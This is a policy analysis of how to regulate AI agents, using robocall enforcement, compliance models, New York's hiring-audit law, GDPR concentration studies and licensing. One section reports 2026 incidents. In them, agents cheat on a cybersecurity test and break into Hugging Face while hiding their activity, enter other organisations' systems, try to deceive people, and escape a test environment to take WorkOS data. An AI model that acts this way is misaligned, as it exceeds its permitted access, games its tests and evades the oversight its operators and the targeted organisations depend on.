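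Phone companies identify callers through a system called STIR/SHAKEN. The caller's phone company attaches a digital signature to each call, with one of three ratings. The highest means the company knows the customer and has confirmed their right to use the displayed number. The second means it knows the customer but has not confirmed their right to the number, and the lowest means it has verified neither, as with many calls from abroad. The recipient's phone company checks the signature and uses the rating to decide whether to connect the call, label it as likely spam or block it. The system cannot detect fraudsters who call from genuine numbers.

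To trace a call, an industry group asks the recipient's phone company which company passed it the call, then asks that company the same question, and so on until it reaches the company where the call began or one that does not answer. Investigators used to need a separate subpoena for each company. Since January 2024, every company has had to reply within 24 hours. The group started 3,606 traces in 2024, a tiny number next to the billions of calls, but one trace can expose the source of millions of similar calls.

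Carriers that do not cooperate can lose access to the network. Each must describe its precautions in a public FCC database, and other carriers must refuse calls that come directly from a company not listed there. In August 2025 the FCC removed 185 providers, all of which had appeared in at least one trace, and then more than 1,200 others. Together, these were about five times the 275 new providers the tracing group had come across in 2024. But new providers can start with rented servers and a virtual office, so the FCC will have to keep removing them. As introduced, the U.S. Senate's *Foreign Robocall Elimination Act* (2026) would have made entry more expensive by requiring each provider to post a $100,000 bond, although this could hurt small honest companies. The bill left committee on 1 June with an amendment replacing its whole text.

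The evidence that these measures reduced robocalls is mixed. The Congressional Research Service reports that large carriers have put STIR/SHAKEN into more than 95% of their networks, but only about 45% of all calls carry a full signature, largely because many small carriers still use old equipment. Some credit the system with an 11% fall in illegal and high-volume calls from 2021 to 2022, but the service finds the effect on total volume hard to isolate. There was also no clear drop after the removals of August 2025, and Americans still received 4.2 billion robocalls the following April. Many of the removed companies may have carried few calls, as some had only failed to correct their paperwork.

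Neither STIR/SHAKEN nor the database covers text messages, which may partly explain why texts grew so quickly. The rules on blocking texts also leave out services such as WhatsApp and iMessage. Rules for agents could similarly push activity towards services that have no duty to check.

### The fake Biden calls

Two days before New Hampshire's Democratic primary in January 2024, voters received calls in which a voice like President Biden's urged them not to vote. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had paid someone $150 to make the recording with AI. The calls displayed the number of a well-known local political figure who had nothing to do with them. Lingo Telecom, the company that put the calls on the network, gave them the highest STIR/SHAKEN rating, although the number did not belong to its customer.

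The FCC wrote to Lingo on 6 February, about two weeks after the calls, and warned that other companies might have to stop accepting its traffic. It later proposed a $2 million fine. In August Lingo settled for $1 million and agreed to check its customers' information more thoroughly. In September the FCC fined Kramer $6 million, and in December it referred the unpaid fine to the Justice Department. A New Hampshire jury acquitted him of related criminal charges in June 2025.

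Lingo, the carrier, faced a much smaller fine than Kramer, but it settled first and changed how it worked because it needed the FCC's permission to stay in business. Kramer had no such reason to cooperate, though as an identified American he should have been easier to collect from than an anonymous caller in Panama. By the same reasoning, a company that needs banks or large platforms to run its agents has more to lose from being cut off than from a fine.

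### Where the comparison breaks down

A robocall must pass through phone companies that the FCC can identify and exclude. The nearest equivalent for agents is a payment, which passes through banks that know their customers and can refuse a transfer. If the property firm's agent pays a fraudster, investigators can follow the $18,000 from bank to bank, much as the industry group traces a call. But an agent running a downloaded model on a private computer can publish an attack without passing through anything like a licensed phone network.

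Private lawsuits over AI agents would probably reach the same kinds of defendants as robocall lawsuits do. Dish had a known address and enough money to pay, whereas Cox's network hid behind foreign companies. A fixed sum per violation would still help people with small losses. If 10,000 people overcharged by $20 could each claim $500, their claims would total $5 million, enough for a lawyer to take the case. The same $5 million could ruin the nurse who sells restored lamps if her agent sent 10,000 unwanted emails by mistake, so a legislature would need to cap the total for careless small sellers.

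The robocall record is also a poor guide to how ordinary businesses respond to fines. Callers like Cox make money by breaking the law, while the property firm wants its agent to pay the right roofer. Collection rates of 0.003% or 8% cover only people regulators had already caught, who mostly could not or would not pay. They leave out companies that checked the do-not-call list because they feared a fine, and nobody has a good count of those.

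The most important difference from AI agents is that each warranty call did little damage. The authorities could therefore let billions of calls go through, recognise the pattern and then cut the callers off, about four years into the scheme by their own account. An agent that deletes a clinic's patient records may do all its damage with one command on the first day, leaving no pattern to trace. Blocking its deployer afterwards would protect other clinics but not restore the records, so for this kind of harm the law would have to require a limit or a human check before the command runs.

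## Whether binding large firms is enough

An authority that can seldom collect fines from small or anonymous operators could leave most of them alone and concentrate on large firms. If large firms run most agents and do most of the damage, a rule that hobbyists ignore can still prevent much of the harm. A large firm has a known address, assets a court can seize, lawyers who read new rules, and a reputation to protect. Some act before the law requires it, as the large carriers in the lorry study did with electronic logs.

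Small firms might also comply without reading the rule. A vendor that sells an agent to both a bank and the ten-person property firm has to satisfy the bank, and may find one version cheaper to maintain than two. The property firm would then get a pause before each payment to a new account, and a log of who approved it, because the bank needed them.

### A simple model of coverage

Let s be the share of harm that large firms cause, c the share of large firms that comply, d the share of small actors that comply, and e the fraction of a complying operator's harm that the rule prevents. The rule then removes this fraction of all harm:

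e × [s × c + (1 − s) × d].

Suppose large firms cause 80% of the harm, small actors cause the rest, and compliance halves the harm from each. If 90% of large firms comply, the rule removes 36% of all harm through them. If only 10% of small actors comply, that removes another 1%. In this case the authority should spend its next dollar on large firms, because getting the remaining 10% of them to comply would remove another 4% of all harm, while tripling compliance among small actors would remove only another 2%.

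Each row below the starting case changes one assumption.

| Assumption | Removed through large firms | Removed through small actors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 36% | 1% | 37% |
| Large firms cause 30% of the harm | 13.5% | 3.5% | 17% |
| 20% of large firms comply | 8% | 1% | 9% |
| Compliance prevents a tenth of the harm | 7.2% | 0.2% | 7.4% |
| 60% of small actors comply, through the products they buy | 36% | 6% | 42% |

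High compliance does not guarantee a large effect. Nearly every large firm could comply with a sign-off rule, but the harm would hardly fall if reviewers signed off as quickly as Cigna's doctors did.

The model also assumes that firms that comply are as harmful as those that don't. If the 10% of large firms that ignore the rule cause half of all large firms' harm, the 36% falls to 20%. An authority should therefore ask how much of the risky activity its rule covers, not only how many firms comply.

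### Who runs agents

Surveys show that large firms use agents more than smaller ones, but they don't measure how many agents each firm runs or what those agents are allowed to do. *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey for the consulting firm McKinsey by Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026), found that 40% of respondents at organisations with at least $1 billion in annual revenue said their employer was scaling agents in at least one part of the business, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the figure stayed at 22%. This widening gap favours a rule aimed at large firms.

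However, these "smaller" organisations include companies with revenue of $900 million, which have plenty of assets and lawyers. The survey counts respondents, so a company whose agents summarise documents can count as much as one whose agents pay suppliers. According to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, the 1,719 responses came from 97 countries, and McKinsey weighted them by each country's contribution to world output. The results therefore describe the world's businesses better than the market any one legislature governs. The survey does not cover people who run agents at home.

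Official American data cover much smaller firms but count any use of AI, which could include using a chatbot to draft emails. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 37% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI between December 2025 and May 2026, compared with less than 20% of firms with four or fewer. Use grew among firms with at least 20 employees but did not change significantly among smaller ones. Poleg's *AI adoption by firm size* charts the same survey up to August and shows a similar gap between large and small firms.

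Small firms are so numerous that they can make up most of the firms using AI even when large firms are more likely to use it. In a hypothetical town with ten large firms and 1,000 tiny ones, rates of 37% and 19% would give about four large users and 190 tiny ones. Weighting by employment corrects for this. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a working paper that uses the Census survey, found that 18% of firms, accounting for 32% of employment, used AI in the winter of 2025–26. The paper puts use at 50% to 60% among very large firms in information, professional services and finance.

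Even the employment-weighted figure is weak evidence of large firms' share of agent activity. It counts everyone who works at a firm that uses AI, including those who never use it themselves, and gives almost no weight to a company with one owner and several hundred agents, the kind of small actor that could do the most damage. The surveys make it plausible that large firms run most business agents, but they cannot support the claim that large firms account for 80% of agent activity, let alone 80% of the harm.

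### Who causes the harm

Several of the best-known incidents of 2026 came from large developers running their own agents. The largest was the July breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Gold (2026), in *An OpenAI test model escaped and broke into a real company’s servers*, reports that the models were trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test and took the information they needed to solve it. Independent investigators later concluded that about 700 agents took part, according to Hindustan Times' *Over 700 AI agents exchanged thousands of messages in Hugging Face hack*, and OpenAI confirmed the number. Many of the agents tried to hide what they were doing. OpenAI acknowledged that some early signals could have prompted it to respond sooner.

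OpenAI has the assets, lawyers and reputation that are supposed to make large firms careful, but it still failed to stop its agents in time. This failure is a reason to bind such firms, but also a reason to doubt that a rule would halve the harm they cause. A duty to isolate the test properly and stop it when an alarm went off would have been more useful than a duty to approve each action, because no reviewer could have read everything that 700 agents did.

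Nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reported that three of its models had entered the systems of three organisations during tests it had set up incorrectly. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, reported an incident in the same fortnight. Lowenstein Sandler's *For the General Counsel* counts the Institute's incident among the first public cases of an agent trying to deceive identified people. The Institute contained it within about an hour of noticing it, and Check Point's *Three AI security disclosures, fourteen days* found no evidence of real-world harm. Lawmakers writing a rule for large firms would have to decide whether it also binds public bodies.

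By October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents, according to a Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026). ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* describes one case that emerged in September, involving an Australian national healthcare database.

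These cases cannot show what share of harm large firms cause, because the public mostly learns of incidents that somebody investigated and disclosed. Large developers keep records, employ security teams and get attention from journalists. Hugging Face detected its intruders before it knew where they came from, but Check Point notes that two of the three organisations in Anthropic's case knew nothing until Anthropic contacted them. If a small company's agent had done the same, perhaps nobody would have found out. A security executive quoted by ITPro warns that firms without good monitoring may not notice what their own agents do.

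Even the known cases are poorly documented. Manifold Security, which sells protection against such incidents, lists 59 publicly reported cases between July 2025 and September 2026 in which an agent did something harmful that its operator had not intended. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that the median time from the first harmful action to disclosure was 70 days, and only 24% of disclosures fully explained the cause.

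Even a small difference in how often large firms' and small actors' incidents are noticed can badly mislead, and the real difference may be large. Suppose that 80 of 100 known incidents came from large firms, and that the public learns of half of large firms' incidents but only one in twenty of small actors'. The true totals would be 160 incidents from large firms and 400 from small actors, so large firms would account for 29% of incidents instead of 80%. If each incident did equal damage, the rule would remove about 16% of the harm instead of 37%. Nobody has measured these detection rates. An authority could start by investigating a random sample of the intrusions and misdirected payments that victims report, and recording who ran any agent involved.

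### Whether large firms comply

New York City's Local Law 144 offers some evidence on compliance, since it binds employers that use AI rather than the companies that build it. Since July 2023, an employer that uses certain automated tools to select candidates for jobs or promotions has had to commission a yearly independent audit comparing the tool's results by sex and race. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool. Each breach can bring a penalty of up to $1,500 a day.

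For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched for these audits and notices about four months after enforcement began, spending up to half an hour on each employer. They and the researchers found published audits from 18 of 391 employers and notices to candidates from 13. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had published an audit. The sample was mainly employers that had hired Cornell University graduates, along with leading internship providers. It probably included many large firms but was not a sample of large firms as such.

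The missing audits do not prove that the other employers broke the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to override other conclusions, including a person's. Each employer judges for itself whether it does any of these things, so two employers with identical software can have different duties. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Some others may have sent notices only to applicants, as the law allows, and the students could not see those notices.

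The compliance rate therefore depends on how many of the 267 employers the law covered, which nobody knows. If it covered 20, the 14 audits would mean 70% compliance, and the model's total would be 29%. If it covered 134, compliance would be about 10% and the total 5%.

Some employers also had a reason not to comply. An audit that shows a lower selection rate for Black applicants can help those applicants sue for discrimination. In interviews for a companion study, auditors said that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. A log of approvals could create the same problem for a firm that runs agents, because a landlord's lawyer could use it to show that nobody had read the invoice.

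Weak enforcement further reduced the risk of breaking the law. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the city's enforcement up to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The responsible city department had found one problem in 32 published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The staff also made test calls to the city's hotline, and 75% of the calls about hiring tools never reached the department. The department has since agreed to most of the recommendations, including better handling of complaints.

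This record means a legislature cannot assume 90% compliance, though it does not show that large firms ignore rules on AI. To get that level of compliance, the legislature needs a scope that firms cannot interpret their way out of and an authority that checks. A rule that applied whenever a firm judged its agents to be "substantially autonomous" would repeat New York's mistake. A threshold based on the agents' permissions would leave the firm much less to decide.

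### Approvals and logs inside the product

Local Law 144 also gives some reason to hope that vendors will help small firms comply. *Null Compliance* found 19 published audits within a month of the law's start, and five came from software vendors that the law did not cover. These vendors presumably wanted to reassure customers who had to comply.

But several employers published only their vendor's report, even though the city's rules call for each employer to add its own data. The 18 audits from employers contained only 13 different reports. An agent's vendor could likewise supply a pause and a log, but the property firm would still have to supply someone who knows the roofer and has time to call him. Without that person, small firms get the paperwork but not the protection. Unless the rule requires the vendor to lock the pause, small firms can also switch it off, as many users of Anthropic's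 coding agent do.

Vendors also reach only firms that buy from them. In the McKinsey survey, 32% of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because it could build the same thing with coding agents. That might mean one minor feature, and Tinkoff and colleagues did not ask whether the product was itself an agent. Still, a firm that builds its own invoice agent from a downloaded model has no approval screen unless it builds one. The table's figure of 60% compliance among small actors is therefore optimistic, although working through vendors may well be the cheapest way to raise compliance above 10%.

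### One operator who can do extreme harm

Average coverage is a sensible measure for misdirected payments, where preventing a third of the losses brings a third of the benefit. But where one agent can cause a disaster, it is the wrong measure because the outcome depends on the most dangerous operator the rules don't bind.

Suppose 1,000 operators run agents that could disable a region's hospitals. Nine hundred are careful firms, each with a 0.01% chance per year of causing such a disaster. The other 100 ignore all rules and each have a 0.2% chance. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster in a year is about 25%. A rule that made all 900 firms perfectly safe would cover 90% of the operators but would lower that chance only to about 18%.

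A recent case shows how much a small operator can now do. In October 2026 a security researcher was testing a free tool that uses agents to look for weaknesses in computer systems. His agent got out of its test environment and took customer data from the software company WorkOS. Origo's *Kiszabadult a tesztkörnyezetéből egy mesterséges intelligencia, majd hackertámadást hajtott végre* (2026) reports that the intrusion began on 25 October and that WorkOS noticed it five days later, after the agent had finished copying the data. The researcher came forward and said he had deleted the data. A rule for large firms would not have bound him, but a simple duty to cut test agents off from the internet might have influenced him, since he was evidently willing to answer for the mistake.

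A group that the security company CrowdStrike links to China used the same tool against more than 200 organisations in 11 days, according to Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026). At nine of them, CrowdStrike confirmed that the attackers had done more after breaking in. The tool's author later withdrew the code, but others had already made more than 12,000 copies. Both cases show that an operator no longer needs a large firm's resources to reach many victims quickly, though neither was a catastrophe.

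The group is weaker evidence against a large-firm rule than it appears, because spies would also ignore a rule that covered small actors. A person also steered the group's agents at the key decisions, so the group would have met a basic sign-off requirement. The objection is strongest for people like the researcher, who might obey a rule that covered them but fall outside one written for large firms. A legislature should therefore set no minimum size for those who run agents with access to hospitals, power grids or hacking tools.

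Targets also need protection, because no duty on deployers will reach everyone. Help Net Security reports that WorkOS acknowledged security failings of its own and has since blocked internet access to its internal tools. Such measures work against agents run by a careless researcher, a spy or a large developer that has lost control of a test, and nobody has to identify the operator first.

### Whether activity would move

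A rule that binds only large firms gives them a reason to have someone else run their agents. A bank could pay a small contractor to process its invoices with agents, or use a subsidiary below the size threshold. Employees could run agents from personal accounts when the firm's own agent keeps stopping for approval. Customers might also switch to exempt competitors if compliance raised large firms' prices.

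In the starting case, the rule reduces harm by 37%. If a quarter of large firms' activity moves to small contractors, of whom only 10% comply, the reduction falls to 29%. If those contractors are also careless enough to do twice the harm with the same work, it falls to 10%. Once slightly more than a third of large firms' activity has moved to such contractors, the rule increases total harm.

There is little evidence on how much activity would move. *Null Compliance* reports that one employer still used automated hiring tools elsewhere but said it had stopped using them for jobs in New York City to comply with the law. That employer changed where it used the tools, so they no longer reached New York applicants, as lawmakers may have wanted. The example is not evidence about contractors, and one answer among 26 employers could not establish a rate.

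Legislatures can make outsourcing less attractive by holding a large firm responsible for agents that others run on its behalf. American courts did something similar when they made Dish pay for its dealer's calls. Under such a rule, the bank would gain no legal advantage by hiring a contractor with no reviewers, though it might still do so if the contractor's agents were harder to trace back to it. The rule would not cover independent small firms that win the bank's customers.

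An authority could use payment records to check whether large firms are shifting unattended payments to contractors. If the firms reported fewer of these payments after the rule took effect while their contractors reported a similar increase, the firms would have moved the risk rather than reduced it. The authority would need figures from before the rule for comparison, so it should start collecting them at least a year before the rule takes effect.

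## Compliance costs and the position of large AI firms

A rule that also binds small firms can prevent more harm, but complying takes a larger share of a small firm's revenue than of a large one's. If complying costs €20,000 a year whatever a firm's size, a firm with revenue of €200,000 spends 10% of it, while one with revenue of €1 billion spends 0.002%.

Some costs do grow with the firm. Let F be the yearly cost that stays the same at any size, R the firm's revenue, and v the cost that comes with each extra euro of revenue. Compliance then takes this share of revenue:

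F/R + v.

Only F/R shrinks as the firm grows, so a rule weighs most on small firms when most of its cost is fixed.

### What a deployer would pay for

A deployer would need a lawyer to work out which duties apply, people to review the agent's actions, software to keep the logs, an outside auditor and probably insurance. The invented budget below compares the ten-person property firm, with $576,000 in revenue, to a national competitor with $1 billion in revenue that sends payments to about 1,700 times as many new accounts.

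| Yearly cost | Property firm | National competitor |
|---|---|---|
| Legal classification | $5,000 | $50,000 |
| Reviewers' time | $300 | $520,000 |
| Logging | $2,000 | $100,000 |
| Audit | $8,000 | $200,000 |
| Insurance | $3,000 | $3,000,000 |
| Total | $18,300 | $3,870,000 |
| Share of revenue | 3.2% | 0.4% |

Most of the gap comes from classification, logging and the audit, which together cost the small firm 2.6% of its revenue and the large one 0.035%. Reviewers' time costs both the same share of revenue, because each new account needs one phone call. A legislature that wants to spare small firms should therefore cut the classification, logging and audit requirements before it cuts review, especially since the phone call stops the fraudster.

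### Estimates for the AI Act

The best-known estimates of what the EU's AI Act will cost derive from one study, which the Brussels think tank CEPS and two consultancies wrote for the European Commission in 2021, when the Act was still a proposal. According to DataGuidance, the study estimated that compliance would add as much as 17% of total investment costs in AI. It used a standard cost model, which adds the cost of meeting the requirements to the cost of proving that a system meets them. The consultancy Intellera (2022) later adapted the model to small and medium-sized firms.

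The Center for Data Innovation also started from the Commission's figures and calculated that the Act would cost European businesses €10.9 billion a year by 2025, and a total of €31 billion over five years. It put the cost to a small business at up to €400,000 for one high-risk product. The Center belongs to ITIF, a think tank whose donors include large technology companies.

Much of the dispute over these numbers concerns the quality management system, the documented procedures the Act requires of providers. CEPS (2021) replied that it had estimated €193,000 to €330,000 to set up an entirely new system and €71,400 a year to maintain it. A firm that already has such a system would pay less. The top of the range plus one year's maintenance comes to €401,400, close to the Center's figure. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Commission staff left this cost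 out of their assessment because most companies that make AI systems already have a quality management system, and said that including it would be "misleading". The Commission also had an interest, since it was promoting the law.

For deployers, the most misleading estimate is probably one quoted by Portfolio Adviser, that the Act would cut profits by 40% at a business with €10 million in turnover that "deploys" a high-risk system. A €400,000 bill would take 40% of that business's profit if it earned a 10% margin. But as CEPS pointed out, only providers need a quality management system, so a business that just runs a system somebody else built would not pay this cost. Even a provider would pay most of it only once.

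Newer figures also come from interested parties. The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* cites a 2025 study by the German AI Association, which represents AI companies. The study gives annual operating costs of €300,000, with more than €200,000 for certification and €100,000 for staff. Certification is again mainly a provider's expense. Nobody has yet measured what Article 26 costs a deployer, because its duties do not apply until December 2027.

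### Large deployers and large vendors

Fixed compliance costs can favor large deployers over small ones. If compliance costs the property firm 3.2% of its revenue and its national competitor 0.4%, the competitor can charge landlords less.

Compliance costs can also give large AI vendors an advantage over small vendors, open-source tools and agents that firms build for themselves. A vendor that spent $1.5 million making its agent compliant would have to add $150 to each customer's bill if it had 10,000 customers, but $15,000 if it had 100. A firm that built its own agent from a downloaded model would have to write the payment pause and the log itself, then pay someone to check them.

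A remedy that helps small deployers can make the small vendor's problem worse. If the property firm can buy most of its compliance from a large vendor for $150, it can keep up with its national competitor, but the small vendor and the open-source project lose a customer.

### Website vendors after the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) provides the closest evidence on both effects. It put broad duties on organisations of every size, many of which relied on outside software. Enforcement began on 25 May 2018.

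In *Privacy & market concentration* (2022), Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg recorded which vendors more than 27,000 websites used during 2018 for jobs such as showing advertisements, hosting content and counting visitors. They browsed each site as if from France. A week after enforcement began, the average site had cut its vendors from 14.5 to 12.4, about 15%, and sites tended to keep the biggest. When a site that had used both Google's advertising platform and another advertising vendor dropped one of them, it kept Google 98.9% of the time.

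To measure concentration, they added up the squares of the vendors' market shares in per cent:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + s_N².

The index is 10,000 for a monopoly and close to zero for a market of many tiny firms. It rose by 17%, from 146 to 171, for all vendors together, and by 25%, from 348 to 436, in advertising. Both increases are large, but from a low base: American regulators at the time called a market highly concentrated only above 2,500. Concentration rose whether or not a site asked its visitors for consent, which suggests that websites, rather than their visitors, chose the large vendors.

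By the end of 2018 the number of vendors per site and the overall concentration had both returned to their earlier levels, but some categories had not fully recovered. Advertising, which regulators scrutinised most, still had 6.3% fewer vendors per site and was 6.3% more concentrated. Johnson and colleagues had no control group, so they trust their later figures less than those from the first week. Sites had been adding vendors for years and might have kept doing so whatever the law. They may also have relaxed because regulators fined no one in this industry until the end of 2020.

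A second study, *European Privacy Law and Global Markets for Data*, followed more than 110,000 websites for 18 months and also found that concentration rose. Most vendors lost market share, while Google gained it. Customers nervous about a new rule on agents might likewise turn to the best-known vendor. Judging by the advertising figures, strict enforcement might prolong that vendor's advantage.

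Miller, Lukic and Skiera (2024), in *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Tracking*, followed 294 publishers until the end of 2019, using those outside the EU as a control group. The average number of trackers, which are pieces of software that collect data about visitors, rose from 16.6 to 22.8 at EU publishers and from 9.3 to 19.4 at the others. If the EU publishers had added as many as the others, they would have ended with 26.7, so the estimated effect is about four fewer trackers, or 15%. The law was particularly effective against trackers that collect and share personal data. This evidence suggests that its benefit lasted beyond 2018, though EU publishers started with far more trackers and might have added fewer even without the law.

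### App developers and small firms after the GDPR

Compliance costs may hurt new products more than existing ones, because a developer has to pay them before knowing whether anyone wants the product. Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, examined 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. More than a third of the available apps disappeared when the GDPR took effect, and the rate at which new ones appeared fell by 47%. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 installations within a year fell nearly as much, so some of the missing apps would have succeeded. Using a model of the market, Janßen and colleagues estimated that the lower entry rate would eventually reduce the value consumers get from apps by about a third.

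Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) objected that Google was already removing apps from its store at the same time. Google had announced in December 2017 that apps would have to meet newer technical standards, and was removing apps without privacy policies. The store lost 116,654 apps in a single day in late March 2018, about eight weeks before the GDPR applied. Apple's store, whose developers faced the same law, lost only about a tenth of its apps over the following quarters, much as it had before. The researchers accept that the law may have made some apps unviable, but think Janßen and colleagues probably overestimated how many.

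Janßen and colleagues surveyed 650 German app developers. One in seven said they had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. These answers are harder to attribute to Google's clear-out. They are evidence that products were lost, but not that a third of the store was. The survey may also understate the damage because it reached only developers who were still in business.

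The costs to existing firms were smaller. Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues (*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, 2024) used seven years of records from a large cloud-computing provider to compare firms in the EU with similar firms in the United States. Two years after the law took effect, the EU firms stored 26% less data than the American ones. Demirer and colleagues inferred that the law had raised the cost of data by 28.6% for the smallest fifth of firms and about 14% for the largest fifth. But data is a small part of most firms' spending, so total production costs rose by only 0.1% to 0.6%, depending on the industry.

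That figure covers only costs that vary with production. It leaves out much of what makes regulation hard on small firms, such as legal fees that are the same however much data a firm handles. The result also may not apply to a company with one owner and several hundred agents, where supervising the agents could be the largest expense.

Most studies of the GDPR's effect on profits find that smaller firms did worse, but their estimates of the size of the effect vary. Koski and Valmari, in *Short-term Impacts of the GDPR on Firm Performance*, found that profit margins at data-intensive European companies grew 1.7 to 3.4 percentage points less than at American ones in the first year, with small and medium-sized firms worst off. *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance* (2022), a working paper by Frey and a co-author, estimated that profits fell 8% across all exposed firms and almost twice that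 at small technology companies, while large technology companies were relatively unaffected. The version published later gives a decline of 2.1% for technology firms.

### Prices and quality under occupational licensing

Occupational licensing is a better guide than the GDPR to what a licence for deployers might do, because the GDPR does not require a licence. In the Obama White House's 2015 review of research on American occupational licensing, stricter licensing was associated with higher prices in nine of eleven studies, but with better quality in only two of twelve.

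Doctors' supervision of nurse practitioners, who are nurses with advanced training, is a close parallel to human sign-off. Some states let nurse practitioners prescribe certain drugs only under a doctor's supervision, and others let them work alone. The economist Morris Kleiner and colleagues found in 2016 that the stricter rules raised the price of a routine child check-up by 3% to 16%. They found no effect on infant deaths or practitioners' malpractice premiums.

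Chiara Farronato and colleagues studied home repairs booked through an online platform. Customers paid attention to prices and reviews but rarely considered whether a tradesperson had a licence. Stricter state licensing rules were associated with higher prices but not with better ratings. However, ratings are a weak measure of safety because customers judge the work they can see, such as the paint, and can't check the wiring behind the wall. Similarly, the landlords would learn nothing about the property firm's AI agent from the firm's reviews until a payment went missing.

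Licensing has worked better where bad work could kill and customers could not judge its quality. Many American states and cities began to license midwives between 1900 and 1940. Economists who compared places that did so at different times estimated that licensing cut maternal deaths by about 7%. This evidence favours licensing deployers whose agents handle patient records or power grids, but gives little support for licensing the nurse who uses an agent to sell restored lamps.

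### The charge that incumbents want regulation

In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries generally obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit, often to keep out competitors. His examples included licensed occupations. Critics make the same charge against large AI companies. In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Sacks was also a venture capitalist, and investors in start-ups have their own reasons to dislike regulation.

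Senator Josh Hawley made a narrower objection in September 2026, after several AI executives called for government regulation. According to MeriTalk, he opposed measures that he said would exempt AI companies from antitrust law, let them collaborate and give them a part in writing the rules. He was about to introduce a bill that would make the same companies liable for their agents, so he was not against regulation itself.

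Large AI companies have not consistently asked for licences. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the Senate in May 2023 that he favoured an agency to license the most capable models. Two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House for relief from state AI laws. Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 that September. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose models, but Meta refused.

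These positions concern developers, not people who run agents. SB 53 puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in revenue, so it seems unlikely to shut out start-ups. A licence for deployers could shut them out more easily. If deployers could get a licence only by using a certified agent, and certification cost $1.5 million, vendors with 10,000 customers would have good reason to support the licence.

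Even then, their support would not show that the rule was bad. A careful company may back a rule because it already complies and is losing customers to cheaper, careless rivals. The main American association of haulage companies supported compulsory electronic logs for lorries, while an association of independent drivers sued to stop them. The logs made drivers obey the limits on working hours but did not reduce accidents, and neither result depended on who had lobbied for the rule.

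Incumbents' support for a rule is still a reason to read its details closely. A legislature should ask who writes the certification standard, whether an open-source project could afford to meet it, and whether the costly parts prevent any harm. A required pause before a payment to a new account would pass this test, because a volunteer can program one in a day, but a required certificate from a body run by existing vendors would fail it.

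### Ways to lower the burden

Scaling duties to an agent's permissions would save the most for the smallest deployers. If a bank caps an agent's payments at $1,000 a month, the law could exempt its deployer from the audit and the classification. This would remove the review of everything below the limit. One deployer could bear a $1,000 loss, but if 100,000 exempt deployers used the same model and a single flaw emptied all their allowances in the same month, they would lose $100 million.

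Standard forms would mainly save lawyers' fees. A deployer could state on a two-page form what the agent may pay, publish or delete, and see which duties follow. The form would suit the invoice agent, but it might miss an unusual risk, such as a browser agent's ability to reach every account its user has open. Deployers may also copy one another's answers without checking their own settings. An inspector could detect this by checking a few forms against the agents' actual settings.

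A government could pay for a free, open-source program that holds risky actions for approval and keeps the log. If the program cost $3 million a year and had 30,000 users, that would be $100 per user per year. Small deployers could use it instead of relying on a large vendor, and small vendors could build it into their own products. But a weakness in the program would expose all its users at once, and a public agency might be slow to update it as agents change. If the law accepted the program as sufficient, vendors with better safeguards might also drop them and use the free version.

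Making vendors do the compliance work is probably cheapest for the property firm, and a vendor can add a pause for human approval to thousands of customers' agents in one update. But the firm would understand its own safeguards less well. An office manager who has never had to decide which payments need approval may not notice that the vendor's default settings allow a payment to a roofer's new account number without it. This option is also the most likely to strengthen large vendors, and customers would find it hard to leave one that held all their logs. The law could require vendors to hand over the logs in a common format and let a home-built agent qualify by passing the same tests as a commercial one.

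Public tools and scaled duties seem better first steps, because they lower costs for small deployers without making them depend on a large vendor. If deployers had to name their vendor when they registered, an authority could calculate the HHI, a measure of market concentration, each year, as Johnson and colleagues did for websites. A lasting rise relative to similar markets not covered by the rule would suggest that compliance was driving customers to the largest vendors. The authority would also need to ask small firms that had stopped using agents why they stopped, since they would no longer appear in the register.
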